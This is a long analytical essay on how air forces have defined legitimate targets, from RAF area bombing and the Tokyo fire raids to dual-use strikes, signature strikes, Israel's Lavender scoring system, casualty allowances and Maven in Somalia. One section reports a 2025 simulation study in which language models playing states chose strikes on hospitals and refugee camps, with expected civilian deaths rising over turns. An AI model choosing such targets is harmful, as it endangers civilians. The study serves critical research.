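| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a radius of five miles covers about 79 square miles, so even a crew in the successful third might have missed an entire town.

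The RAF chose targets big enough to hit, rather than waiting for better equipment or looking for targets that were easier to find, such as ports. In September 1941 the air staff calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. On February 14, 1942, the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians, above all factory workers, its main target. The commentary in *Area bombing* notes that the British government would have considered such an instruction illegal before the war. The directive listed industrial areas, which a reader might have taken to mean factories. The next day the chief of the air staff, Charles Portal, wrote to make clear that the aiming points were built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft works.

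Gray describes Britain's move to area bombing as incremental, and he seems to be right. It began before the Butt report, which is usually credited with causing it. In December 1940, after the German raid on Coventry, British crews were ordered to aim at the center of Mannheim. A directive of July 1941, about six weeks before the report, named civilian morale as a target alongside the railways. The report made the older policy of targeting sites such as rail yards impossible to defend, since nobody could go on claiming that night raids were hitting them.

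### The housing memorandum

The best-known argument for bombing houses came six weeks after the directive. Frederick Lindemann, a physicist who had become Lord Cherwell, was Churchill's scientific adviser. On March 30, 1942, he sent the prime minister a short calculation:

1. One ton of bombs on a built-up area makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. An average bomber drops about 40 tons before the enemy shoots it down.
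3. Britain expects to have about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943, which could drop 400,000 tons between them.
4. If half of that falls on Germany's 58 largest towns, it will be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless.

Those towns had about 22 million inhabitants, so most of them, or roughly a third of all Germans, would lose their homes. Lindemann added that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than the death of friends or even relatives, and he thought it would break their spirit.

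Other scientists disputed the numbers. Henry Tizard, who advised the air staff, expected 7,000 bombers and thought only a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. Patrick Blackett, later a Nobel laureate in physics, thought the estimate of the damage was about six times too high. The claim about morale was also weak. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of its air force's official history, reports that closer study of the English cities Lindemann had cited found no panic. Raids on Hull and Birmingham had reduced production by no more than 5%. One officer had concluded from the bombing of Bristol that morale was more vulnerable than factories, but he later admitted he had been wrong and recommended attacking the factories.

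The early raids gave the critics more evidence. On the night of March 28, Bomber Command attacked Lübeck with 234 aircraft. Its new head, Arthur Harris, chose Lübeck partly because the city's old timbered houses would burn well. The raid destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged 1,976 more, over 90% of them homes. It killed 312 people and left 15,000 homeless. In April, four raids on Rostock destroyed 70% of the old town, but the Heinkel aircraft works there was back at full production within three days, according to the Government of Canada history.

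Defenders of area bombing argued that it was legal because no treaty on air war was in force, German cities were defended by guns and fighters, and those cities contained war industry. The first two arguments had some merit at the time. The third cannot explain Portal's note, which directed crews away from the industry. A later chapter of the Government of Canada history concludes that killing and injuring civilians was becoming as much Bomber Command's main purpose as destroying built-up areas.

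British ministers kept telling Parliament that the targets were military. Harris disliked the pretense, and in October 1943 he asked the Air Ministry to say openly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German workers. The ministry refused. Public support for the old rule was still strong enough that ministers preferred to call whole cities military targets rather than drop the claim.

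### The workshops of Tokyo

American air commanders entered the war with a doctrine of bombing selected factories by day, but over Japan, cloud and very strong winds made their bombing inaccurate. On the night of March 9, 1945, General Curtis LeMay sent 325 B-29 bombers to Tokyo at low altitude, loaded with incendiaries. Of these, 279 reached the target and 14 were lost. The raid burned about 16 square miles of the city, destroyed more than 267,000 buildings, and left over a million people homeless. Most estimates of the dead are between 90,000 and 100,000, though some are higher.

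The main justification for firebombing Japanese cities was that industry was mixed in with housing. Large factories bought parts from thousands of small workshops scattered among wooden houses, so in this view the neighborhood itself counted as a factory. LeMay later recalled a drill press sticking up through the wreckage of every home.

The claim that Tokyo's war production was spread through small workshops and homes was partly true. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that plants with fewer than 250 workers accounted for half of the city's industrial output and that the fire raids had damaged them severely. But it also found that Japan had almost eliminated industry in private homes by 1944. American planners had also drawn the target zone around a district with about 100,000 people per square mile, largely because it would burn, which suggests that they were not looking mainly for workshops.

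Even an accurate count of workshops would not have justified the attack under the later Protocol. If one house in ten held a lathe, the target as defined still included the other nine. Article 51 now forbids attackers to treat separate military objectives in a city as a single one, and the argument about workshops depended on doing so.

By the summer some American officers had also widened the definition of who could be targeted. Japan had begun enrolling most men and many women in a volunteer corps to resist an invasion. In July 1945 an intelligence officer of the US Fifth Air Force, Colonel Harry Cunningham, concluded that "there are no civilians in Japan". Some of the volunteers might have fought, but the cities also held small children, who were not in the corps.

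### Power stations in Iraq and Serbia

Lawyers and officers often describe objects that serve both civilians and armed forces as "dual-use", but Additional Protocol I recognizes only military objectives and civilian objects. A power station that supplies both a radar and a hospital is a military objective if it passes both parts of the test in article 52. Only the rules on proportionality and precautions then protect the hospital's patients.

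In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition attacked Iraq's power grid and water treatment systems as dual-use targets. By the end of the war, Iraq was generating about 4% as much electricity as before. Pumps and sewage plants stopped, and people drank from polluted rivers. Alexander's *Between Distinction and Destruction* lists the resulting public health crisis among its examples of how such categories expose civilians to harm. The demographer Beth Daponte later estimated that the war killed about 3,500 civilians directly and about 111,000 people afterwards through its effects on health. Sanctions and a failed uprising also did great damage that year, so nobody can say how many of those later deaths were due to the loss of electricity.

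Defenders of bombing Iraq's power grid argue that air defenses and command posts used the same grid as civilians, and that bombing could not cut power to the military alone. Disabling the radars probably saved aircrews' lives. But important military sites usually have generators, while most homes and many clinics do not. American planners also told The Washington Post in 1991 that they had wanted the damage to give them leverage over Iraq after the war, since Iraq could not rebuild the grid without foreign help.

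In May 1999 NATO aircraft dropped graphite filaments on Serbia's power lines, short-circuiting them and briefly blacking out about 70% of the country. Later that month they used explosives, which did lasting damage. Michael Short, the American general in charge of the air campaign, said openly that he wanted influential citizens of Belgrade to wake up without power or gas, with their bridge to work lying in the Danube, and to ask President Slobodan Milošević how much more they would have to take. *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* points out that people in Belgrade had already protested against Milošević for months without effect, and that the bombs hit some of the cities that opposed him most.

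Short's explanation is hard to reconcile with the legal test. Just Security's *Beyond the Vanishing Point?* (2026) stresses that both the object's contribution and the advantage from destroying it must be military, and complains that attackers often treat "dual-use" as blanket permission to attack. Civilians' anger at their president is a political advantage. But if cutting the power did disable Serbian air defenses, the attack could still pass article 52, because a general's extra motive doesn't make a lawful target unlawful. Proportionality is harder to judge, and depends on whether planners count the deaths that follow weeks later from dirty water. Planners in 1999 could have foreseen such deaths from the Iraqi example.

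The political scientist Janina Dill interviewed dozens of American officers and others involved in choosing targets. She argues that the law requires a "logic of sufficiency", in which armies attack only what is directly connected to the contest between them and leave larger political goals aside. She found that American practice follows a "logic of efficiency", which favors the attacks that bring about the political result soonest. More lawyers helped choose targets than before, but the law's terms were loose enough for them to approve much of what commanders wanted.

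*Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* points to a small change in wording. The treaty prohibits violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians, but a 2013 targeting manual from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff prohibited violence "solely intended" to spread fear. Under the manual's wording, an attack meant mainly to terrorize a city could be lawful if it also had some minor military use.

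### Objects that pay for the war

Unlike most countries, the United States also treats "war-sustaining" objects as military objectives, including parts of the economy that support an enemy's ability to fight but aren't used in the fighting. A refinery that fuels tanks would usually qualify under the ordinary test. Countries disagree about targets such as an oil field whose exports earn money the enemy may spend on tanks.

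American lawyers trace the idea that an enemy's sources of revenue are legitimate targets to the Civil War, when Union forces destroyed Confederate cotton because the South sold it to buy arms. More recently, the United States attacked the oil trade that partly financed the Islamic State. On November 16, 2015, American aircraft destroyed 116 tanker trucks in eastern Syria, about 45 minutes after dropping leaflets that warned the drivers, who were probably civilians, to run. Defenders of such strikes argue that money buys weapons, and that burning an enemy's trucks may shorten a war with fewer deaths than fighting its soldiers would, which seems plausible in this case.

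The objection is that almost everything in an economy sustains a war, since even bakeries pay taxes. Alexander warns that the doctrine could extend to food production, and Just Security argues that the link to military action is often too remote and the expected advantage speculative. Supporters can answer that they would attack only major sources of revenue, but that tests the size of the revenue rather than its contribution to military action, and neither the treaty nor the American doctrine sets a minimum.

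The doctrine about objects can also spread to people. In August 2009, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had put 50 Afghans on a list of people to capture or kill because it believed they were drug traffickers with ties to the Taliban. If the Pentagon listed them because drug money paid for the insurgency, the same reasoning would apply to a banker.

### People chosen by their behavior

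In 2008 the CIA began launching drone strikes in Pakistan against people whose names it did not know. Analysts watched for patterns of behavior, or signatures, that they associated with militants, and the attacks became known as signature strikes.

The legal case for this is reasonable. Soldiers rarely know the name of the person shooting at them. Someone who performs a continuous combat function for an armed group may be attacked at any time, and behavior is often the only evidence of that function. Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, wrote that the agency made no excuses about killing lower-ranking terrorists, because in war it is "regrettably necessary to kill foot soldiers, too".

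Whether Hayden is right depends on which behavior counts. In 2013, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller reviewed the signatures that journalists had reported and concluded that some were adequate, such as handling explosives or transporting weapons for al-Qaeda. He found others inadequate, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity. On March 17, 2011, a strike on a large gathering of men in Datta Khel, Pakistan, killed about 40 people. Pakistani officials and survivors said most of the dead were elders and others who had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials insisted that they were militants.

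A 2012 New York Times investigation found that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian, so this practice would have reversed that presumption. In 2016 the director of national intelligence denied that the government treated all such men as combatants. At the same time, the administration put civilian deaths from its strikes outside active war zones at between 64 and 116, well below the lowest independent count.

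*Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* also cites The Intercept's reporting, based on leaked documents, that nearly 90% of the people killed in one set of drone strikes in 2012 and 2013 were not the intended targets. The military labeled them "enemy killed in action". Some of them may well have been fighters, since men who travel with a commander often are. But because they were all given the same label, no one could tell from the records how many were not.

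### Who was put on Lavender's lists

Lavender, the Israeli program that scored people in Gaza, automates much the same search for suspicious patterns and applies it to a whole population. The account of who went on its lists comes from unnamed officers who spoke to +972 Magazine.

Before October 2023, they said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army was prepared to kill at home even if there were civilians around him. After the Hamas attack, the army applied the term to every member of the military wing of Hamas, whatever his rank. Officers had built the files on commanders one at a time and could not have done that for tens of thousands of junior men, so they used Lavender to generate the names.

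Commanders made this decision, so the software is not to blame for it. The decision has a legal defense, because the law of war lets armies attack privates as well as generals, and an armed group's junior fighters have no better claim to protection than conscripts in a regular army. But that defense covers only people who really are fighters. The software did make the category easier to widen, because a program could now fill it. The Israeli army reportedly widened its targets when its software could find a large number of them, unlike Britain, which had done so because its bombers could find so little.

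The score threshold changed the definition of a legitimate target again. One officer said that the number of names depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined the term more broadly, the program began to return police officers and civil defense workers. The officer thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. Police and civil defense workers are normally civilians, so by this account the lists sometimes included people whom the law protects.

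The officers also described a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a man on the list entered his family's house. One said that the army bombed such homes "as a first option" because it was easier than attacking the men in military buildings. A fighter does not regain protection by going home, so attacking him there may still comply with the principle of distinction. The danger to his wife and children is weighed only when judging proportionality, and the lower his rank, the less military advantage his death offers to weigh against theirs. Widening the definition of who could be targeted therefore also led to attacks on thousands of ordinary homes.

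The IDF denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and no court has tested the officers' account.

### A definition made of data

An army that trains a classifier to identify fighters gives it a definition of "fighter", even if nobody writes one down. That definition consists of the training labels, which mark certain people as fighters, and the threshold, which sets how closely someone else must resemble them to be classified as one.

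One source who had worked with the army's data science team told +972 that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the training data. The examples included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, including civil defense workers. A program trained on such examples would learn that working night shifts with a radio, or calling the same ministry office every day, is typical of an operative.

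Suppose developers train a program only on confirmed fighters, then use it to score people out of 100 by how closely they resemble those examples. Police officers resemble fighters in some ways, and the average officer scores 55. With a threshold of 75, few officers are put on the target list. If the developers add 200 police officers to the training examples, the average officer might score 80, which would put most of the force on the list. An army could get the same result by lowering the threshold to 50 instead. In both cases, most police officers are now treated as targets, although the wording of the written order, "members of the military wing", hasn't changed.

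Israel once argued publicly for a wider definition of a legitimate target. Its aircraft killed dozens of police officers at a ceremony in Gaza City on December 27, 2008, and the next year the government published a legal argument that the Gaza police were part of Hamas's fighting forces. A United Nations inquiry rejected that argument for the police as a whole. Because Israel had published its argument, critics could answer it. If developers instead label police as fighters in an AI system's training examples, a lawyer reviewing individual strikes may never learn of that decision.

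An army could partly remedy this problem by requiring its lawyers to approve a written definition for the labels, and to approve it again whenever somebody changed the threshold. Lawyers can review a numerical threshold and a list of training examples because, unlike an analyst's hunch, both can be kept and inspected. They would also need to check who the program had put on its list, because a program can learn a pattern that nobody intended.

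### Language models choosing targets

Language models can also propose targets or plans. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which actions three models chose in simulated wars. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries in an air crisis lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose up to three of 30 possible actions. Fifteen were steps short of a strike, such as messages and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets such as a power facility or railway station, and five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten in each of three regions.

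| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The six countries could make up to 252 choices in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1 used little more than 1% of them on civilian targets. But the targets were clearly labeled, so a model that picked the refugee camp had been shown the words "refugee camp". The region made no significant difference to how often the models hit civilian targets.

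Drinkall also gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5 and a residential city as 221. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the number for each type was fixed, the increase came entirely from the models choosing more harmful types of target. The models had not redefined what counted as a legitimate target, but the drift is a reason to worry about planning software that builds each proposal on its own earlier ones.

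The experiment has serious limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to choose one. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether officers given the same list would have done better or worse. The three models are several generations old, and none was adapted for military use, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems that armed forces have today.

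The finding on dual-use targets may be the more useful result. Every model chose at least five times as many dual-use targets as civilian ones, and the models did not differ significantly in how often they chose dual-use targets. A filter that removed hospitals and refugee camps from a model's proposals would leave in all the railway stations and power facilities. Some of those strikes could be lawful, but only after someone had worked out, in the case of a station, how the enemy's army was using it that day and how many passengers were likely to be inside.

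## Judging attacks by precision and procedure instead of by harm

An attack on a railway station can be lawful and accurate and still kill a trainload of passengers. Lawyers who review it will mostly ask what the attackers knew and did, because it would be unfair to blame a commander for deaths that nobody could have foreseen. But an air force that judges itself only by its methods can kill many civilians while believing, often sincerely, that it is protecting them.

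### How American airmen adopted the language of discrimination

In the 1920s many American advocates of air power argued that bombing cities was humane because it would shorten wars. To gauge how far others agreed, Goddard and Larkin coded the moral arguments in 79 articles and editorials published between 1922 and 1935 in The New York Times and international law journals. From 1925 on, the arguments were almost evenly split between the view that bombing was humane and the norm of discrimination, their term for the rule that lawyers call distinction.

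Army and Navy officers who condemned attacks on civilians had an interest in doing so, because they wanted to keep the airmen under their control. In 1925 Navy Captain William Pye told a presidential board that if Americans thought seriously about the morality of strategic bombing, they would reject it, and with it the "principal excuse for an independent air service".

During the 1930s the airmen changed their argument. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught that an enemy's economy was an "industrial fabric", which would collapse if bombers destroyed a few vital points such as oil plants, rail hubs and ball-bearing factories. The B-17, a long-range bomber, and the Norden bombsight, an aiming device that the Navy had wanted for attacks on ships, made this look practical. With this doctrine, the airmen could claim a mission of their own without openly challenging the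 Army, and they could use their critics' moral language. Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the air forces in the Second World War, said that the bomber, properly used, became "the most humane of all weapons".

Some officers meant this, but others did not much care. Major Harold George told a federal commission in 1934 that industry was a better target than civilians because hitting it would produce better results, not because bombing civilians "might violate some precept of humanity".

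Goddard and Larkin argue that the airmen's motive made little difference. Once the airmen had defended their doctrine in terms of discrimination, the moral case for terror bombing almost disappeared from American debate. People also began to judge discrimination by whether the air force had followed precise methods instead of by whether civilians died.

### Which came first, the norm or the weapon?

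Most scholars who study norms take the opposite view. They argue that the norm of protecting noncombatants was weak before the Second World War and grew stronger afterwards, partly because of public anger over the bombing of Korea and Vietnam and partly because of Additional Protocol I. The stronger norm then pushed the United States toward precise weapons. Realists, who doubt that norms affect military doctrine much, think air forces want accuracy simply because it works.

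The dates don't entirely fit Goddard and Larkin's account. They write that the school put the industrial theory at the center of its teaching by 1934, with the technology "now in hand", but the B-17 did not fly until July 1935. A 1934 text from the school also warned that attacks on cities would bring the "wrath of world opinion", which suggests that the norm against such attacks had some force before the airmen adopted it.

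The realists have a good example from Vietnam. American pilots flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge before laser-guided bombs brought it down in 1972, and they would have wanted those bombs even if nobody had lived nearby. But once an air force can hit a bridge without hitting the houses around it, damage to the houses becomes harder to excuse. The usual account therefore seems stronger for recent decades than for the 1930s. Goddard and Larkin's more important claim, that people came to treat precise methods as a proxy for low civilian harm, could be true whichever came first.

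### Precision bombing over Germany

American bombers attacked Germany mostly by day, so that crews could see their targets, while the British burned cities at night. But no single crew could expect to hit a factory from high altitude, so commanders sent large formations that dropped their bombs together. In 1941 one air commander calculated that getting nine hits on a canal lock would take more than 120 bombers and over 1,000 bombs, about 99% of which would miss. After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, a circle of some 72 acres.

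Cloud made bombing much less accurate. From September 1943 the Americans also bombed by radar, which could show the outline of a city through cloud but rarely an individual factory. When crews used it through unbroken cloud in late 1944, about one bomb in 500 landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

According to Goddard and Larkin, American commanders admitted that radar bombing would kill more civilians but did not think they had given up on precision. The commanders defended radar as an aid to discrimination, saying it let crews give priority to military targets even when they could not see the ground. But radar also encouraged them to fly missions in weather that would once have grounded their planes, and to choose targets large enough to show up on the screen. These were often rail yards, many of them next to dense housing. As a result, more bombs were dropped near people's homes.

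There is good evidence that many of the generals were sincere. In private letters they resisted joining British attacks on morale, and one wrote of the RAF's "baby killing schemes". General Ira Eaker warned that history should never convict them of "throwing the strategic bomber at the man on the street". Their forces also took heavy losses carrying out their doctrine. In one raid on Schweinfurt, the Germans shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers, and 593 airmen were lost.

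Goddard and Larkin take these losses as a sign that the norm mattered, since bombing cities by night would have been safer. This is less convincing because the generals also expected daylight raids to do more damage to the German war economy. They did not always follow the doctrine, either. When American crews attacked Münster on October 10, 1943, they aimed at the city center.

On February 3, 1945, nearly 1,000 American bombers attacked Berlin. General Jimmy Doolittle had told crews to aim at transport facilities and government districts. The raid killed close to 3,000 people, by recent estimates. In early March, after British and American raids had destroyed Dresden, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked for photographs of the city "to establish that our objectives were, as usual, military in character". Photographs might show what the crews had aimed at, but they could not resolve objections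 to the number of people killed.

### Collateral damage and double effect

Collateral damage is the harm that an attack on a military objective does to civilians and civilian objects that are not its target. This harm is lawful only if the attack meets the requirements of proportionality and precautions. The term does not cover civilians who are targeted by mistake. If an army bombs a man because its software mistook him for a fighter, his death is a misidentification, while any harm to his children in the same attack is collateral damage. If the army still counts him as a fighter, it will report only the children as civilian deaths.

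The term also does not imply a small number of deaths. In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two American attacks in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). One of the attacks was on a port, and a more accurate bomb does not protect the people who work at its target.

The moral idea behind the term is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense. It permits an act that a person foresees will have a bad effect, if four conditions hold. The act must be acceptable in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm.

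Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill ten neighbors. The act may meet all four conditions. If the pilot kills the same ten neighbors to frighten the factory's workers into staying home, the act fails because the deaths are the means to that end. The doctrine therefore cannot excuse bombing houses to break morale. It also doesn't excuse unlimited harm, since killing 500 neighbors to destroy a small workshop would fail the fourth condition.

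Michael Walzer thought this still demanded too little of soldiers. He added that they must try to reduce the harm and accept some risk to themselves to do so. By that standard, an air force does wrong if it bombs a junior fighter at home because that is easier than finding him at a base, even if nobody wishes his family harm.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected to the doctrine by pointing out that a terror bomber could claim to need people only to seem dead until the enemy surrendered. Few people would accept this excuse, but it shows how easily someone can redescribe an intention. Officers in 1945 could make a simpler claim, that they had burned a district intending only to destroy the workshops in it. The historian Sahr Conway-Lanz, whose work Goddard and Larkin discuss, argues that Americans came to accept the deaths of civilians as long as nobody had targeted them.

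### Casualty allowances

Proportionality has no numerical threshold, so some armed forces have set one. This casualty allowance is the maximum number of expected civilian deaths at which officers at a given level of command may approve an attack. American doctrine called it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The threshold was therefore a rule about who had to approve a strike and did not limit how many civilians it could be expected to kill.

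This system is reasonable in that planners have to estimate civilian deaths, and the gravest decisions go to someone who must answer for them politically. But an allowance of 30 deaths does not establish that the target is worth 30 lives, or even one. An attack expected to kill an army clerk and five civilians may be unlawful even though it is far below the limit. Officers in a hurry may also come to treat the limit as permission.

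Precise weapons and high-level approval did not prevent bad results in Iraq. Human Rights Watch examined the 50 strikes that American forces acknowledged making on Iraqi leaders and found that none had killed its intended target. The strikes did kill dozens of civilians. The bombs landed where planners aimed them, but analysts had located many of the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to about 100 meters.

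The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant, when it had previously allowed none. They said that on several occasions it allowed more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, published a similar account in December 2024. On the afternoon of October 7, 2023, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk five and only rarely ten or more. A second order, on October 8, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians in total each day. Military officials described this limit as a precaution, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the Times that officers might treat it as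 a quota. The army dropped the daily limit after two days. It tightened the rules from November, but they stayed looser than before the war.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack and said its methods had consistently followed the law. Responding to +972's allegations, it said it assesses each target individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm. It added that commanders must judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on its results.

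That is a correct statement of the law, but it makes the estimate very important. +972's sources said that for junior targets the army often did not check who was in the house. Software took the usual number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left. Suppose 30 people live in a building and the army thinks half the neighborhood has fled. The estimate is 15, which is within an allowance of 20, and an officer approves the strike. If nobody has left this building, the strike endangers 30 civilians even though everyone has followed the procedure.

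Limiting the civilian deaths allowed in each strike also does not limit the total. Twenty civilian deaths for each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked would come to 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population. The actual toll was far lower because the army did not attack everyone on the list and many attacks killed far fewer than 20 civilians.

Commanders have sometimes worked under a limit on total civilian deaths. In May 1944 Churchill, worried about the bombing of French railways before the Normandy landings, asked his air commanders to keep French civilian deaths below 10,000. That is a terrible number, but because it was a total, they had to consider deaths across the whole campaign.

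### How better accuracy can raise the total

The number of civilians an air campaign kills is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilian deaths per strike. If an air force halves that average but carries out four times as many strikes, it kills twice as many civilians.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 400 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2 | 1 |
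| Total civilian deaths | 200 | 400 |

If civilian deaths per strike fall from 2 to 1 while the number of strikes quadruples, total civilian deaths double. An official could still truthfully say that each strike is twice as safe for civilians. With four times as many strikes, the total falls only if deaths per strike drop below 0.5.

Better accuracy can lead to more strikes. Targets that were once too close to a school or an apartment block become acceptable, and each attack costs less. Goddard and Larkin quote an American major on the battle for Mosul, in Iraq, where fighters moved from building to building and precision strikes followed them, "leaving a swath of death and destruction in their wake".

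The total can mislead too. The 400 strikes may have destroyed four times as many rocket launchers, or made it unnecessary to shell a town with artillery. They should be compared with what the air force would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. If it would have left the extra 300 targets alone, the new system caused 200 additional deaths, and somebody should be able to say what the extra strikes achieved.

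### Where precision has spared civilians

Precision has nevertheless saved lives, and the best evidence comes from comparing attackers who wanted to spare civilians. On the night of April 20, 1944, British bombers attacked the La Chapelle rail yard, a military target in Paris, a city they hoped to liberate, and killed more than 600 people. In 1999 NATO dropped over 23,000 bombs and missiles on Yugoslavia in 78 days. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths, fewer than in the single raid on Paris. Guidance explains only part of the difference, because NATO also avoided many targets in cities and most of its weapons were still unguided. Still, it is hard to believe that Second World War bombers could have fought the same campaign with anywhere near so few civilian deaths.

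American drone strikes in Pakistan suggest that civilian deaths depend heavily on the rules for using a weapon. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 128 strikes and between 89 and 197 civilian deaths in 2010, compared with 27 strikes and no more than four civilian deaths in 2013. By then the Obama administration had adopted a standard of "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt. The drones were much the same, so most of the improvement probably came from restraint in using them. In 2022, after analysts had studied a house in Kabul for months, the United States killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on its balcony and reported no other casualties.

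The results were much worse where fighters held a city. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State had some of the most accurate weapons in the world, but Airwars' *Annual Report 2019* estimates that the coalition probably killed at least 4,677 civilians in Iraq and Syria in 2017, the year of the heaviest fighting in Mosul and Raqqa.

### Somalia after Maven

Palantir says Maven is critical to protecting civilians in war. The closest thing to a public test of that claim comes from Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the third row is calculated from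 them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. This is worse than the invented example above, in which each strike became safer.

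The figures do not show that AI reduced harm or that it caused harm. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that for most of the Obama years, commanders also had to judge that a member of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting the Somali government, threatened the United States before attacking. Under the new directive they could kill anyone they considered a member, and officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes.

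Judging by the yearly figures, the rules seem to have mattered more than the software, at least at first. American forces carried out 14 strikes in 2016, according to Amnesty International figures in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. They carried out 35 in 2017, according to US Africa Command figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Maven arrived only near the end of that year. The number then rose more slowly, to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The period before Maven also includes about eight months under the looser rules, so comparing strikes before and after Maven does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones.

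Civilian deaths did not closely track the number of strikes. Airwars' annual report lists at least 26 alleged civilian deaths from American action in Somalia in 2019, 21 of them in the first three months. The command had carried out 28 strikes by mid-March, which leaves about 35 strikes and five of the alleged deaths for the rest of the year. Maven had reached the country long before, so something else must explain most of that difference. It may have been chance, since with numbers this small, two or three bad strikes can change the result for a whole year.

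The death counts are also open to dispute. Airwars' two totals add up to 104 deaths in four years, but its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007, counting deaths that American forces had confirmed or at least two credible sources had reported. The 104 therefore probably include allegations with weaker support, unless Airwars has since revised its records. Africa Command has confirmed five deaths and says that al-Shabaab has pressured local people into making false claims. The change between the two periods may be more reliable than either total, provided that local reporting did not improve between them.

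A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon has the records for this but rarely says which strikes used AI. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that in 2025 Africa Command also stopped publishing its assessments of civilian harm. Outsiders now have even less evidence for checking the results of the methods officials describe.

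### Individual reasons for bombing everything

The Israeli army said that it used advanced software to choose targets in its October 2023 bombing of Gaza, yet whole neighborhoods were soon in ruins. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman concludes that the argument for AI targeting had shifted from accuracy to the rate of destruction. She cites an Israeli military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, who said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

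The sociologist Ori Schwarz offers a different answer in a 2026 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. He thinks the software's ability to tell one case from another did matter, because it supplied reasons for attacks. In his account, the army wanted to destroy and kill on a large scale, but its procedures required lawyers to help approve each target, and pilots saw themselves as attacking only legitimate targets. By combining and ranking intelligence, the software could connect thousands of buildings and people to Hamas, each through its own pieces of data. Each attack then had its own justification, even though nearly everyone was treated the same.

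One reserve officer Schwarz interviewed described a building complex with a missile underneath. Destroying it would kill hundreds of residents, but the officer said the missile "gives me the moral cover". Another said he had tested the software against intelligence officers and found it right more often, so relying on the officers would have meant bombing more innocent people. Schwarz argues that even a system without errors could have led to mass killing, because it made so many more attacks possible.

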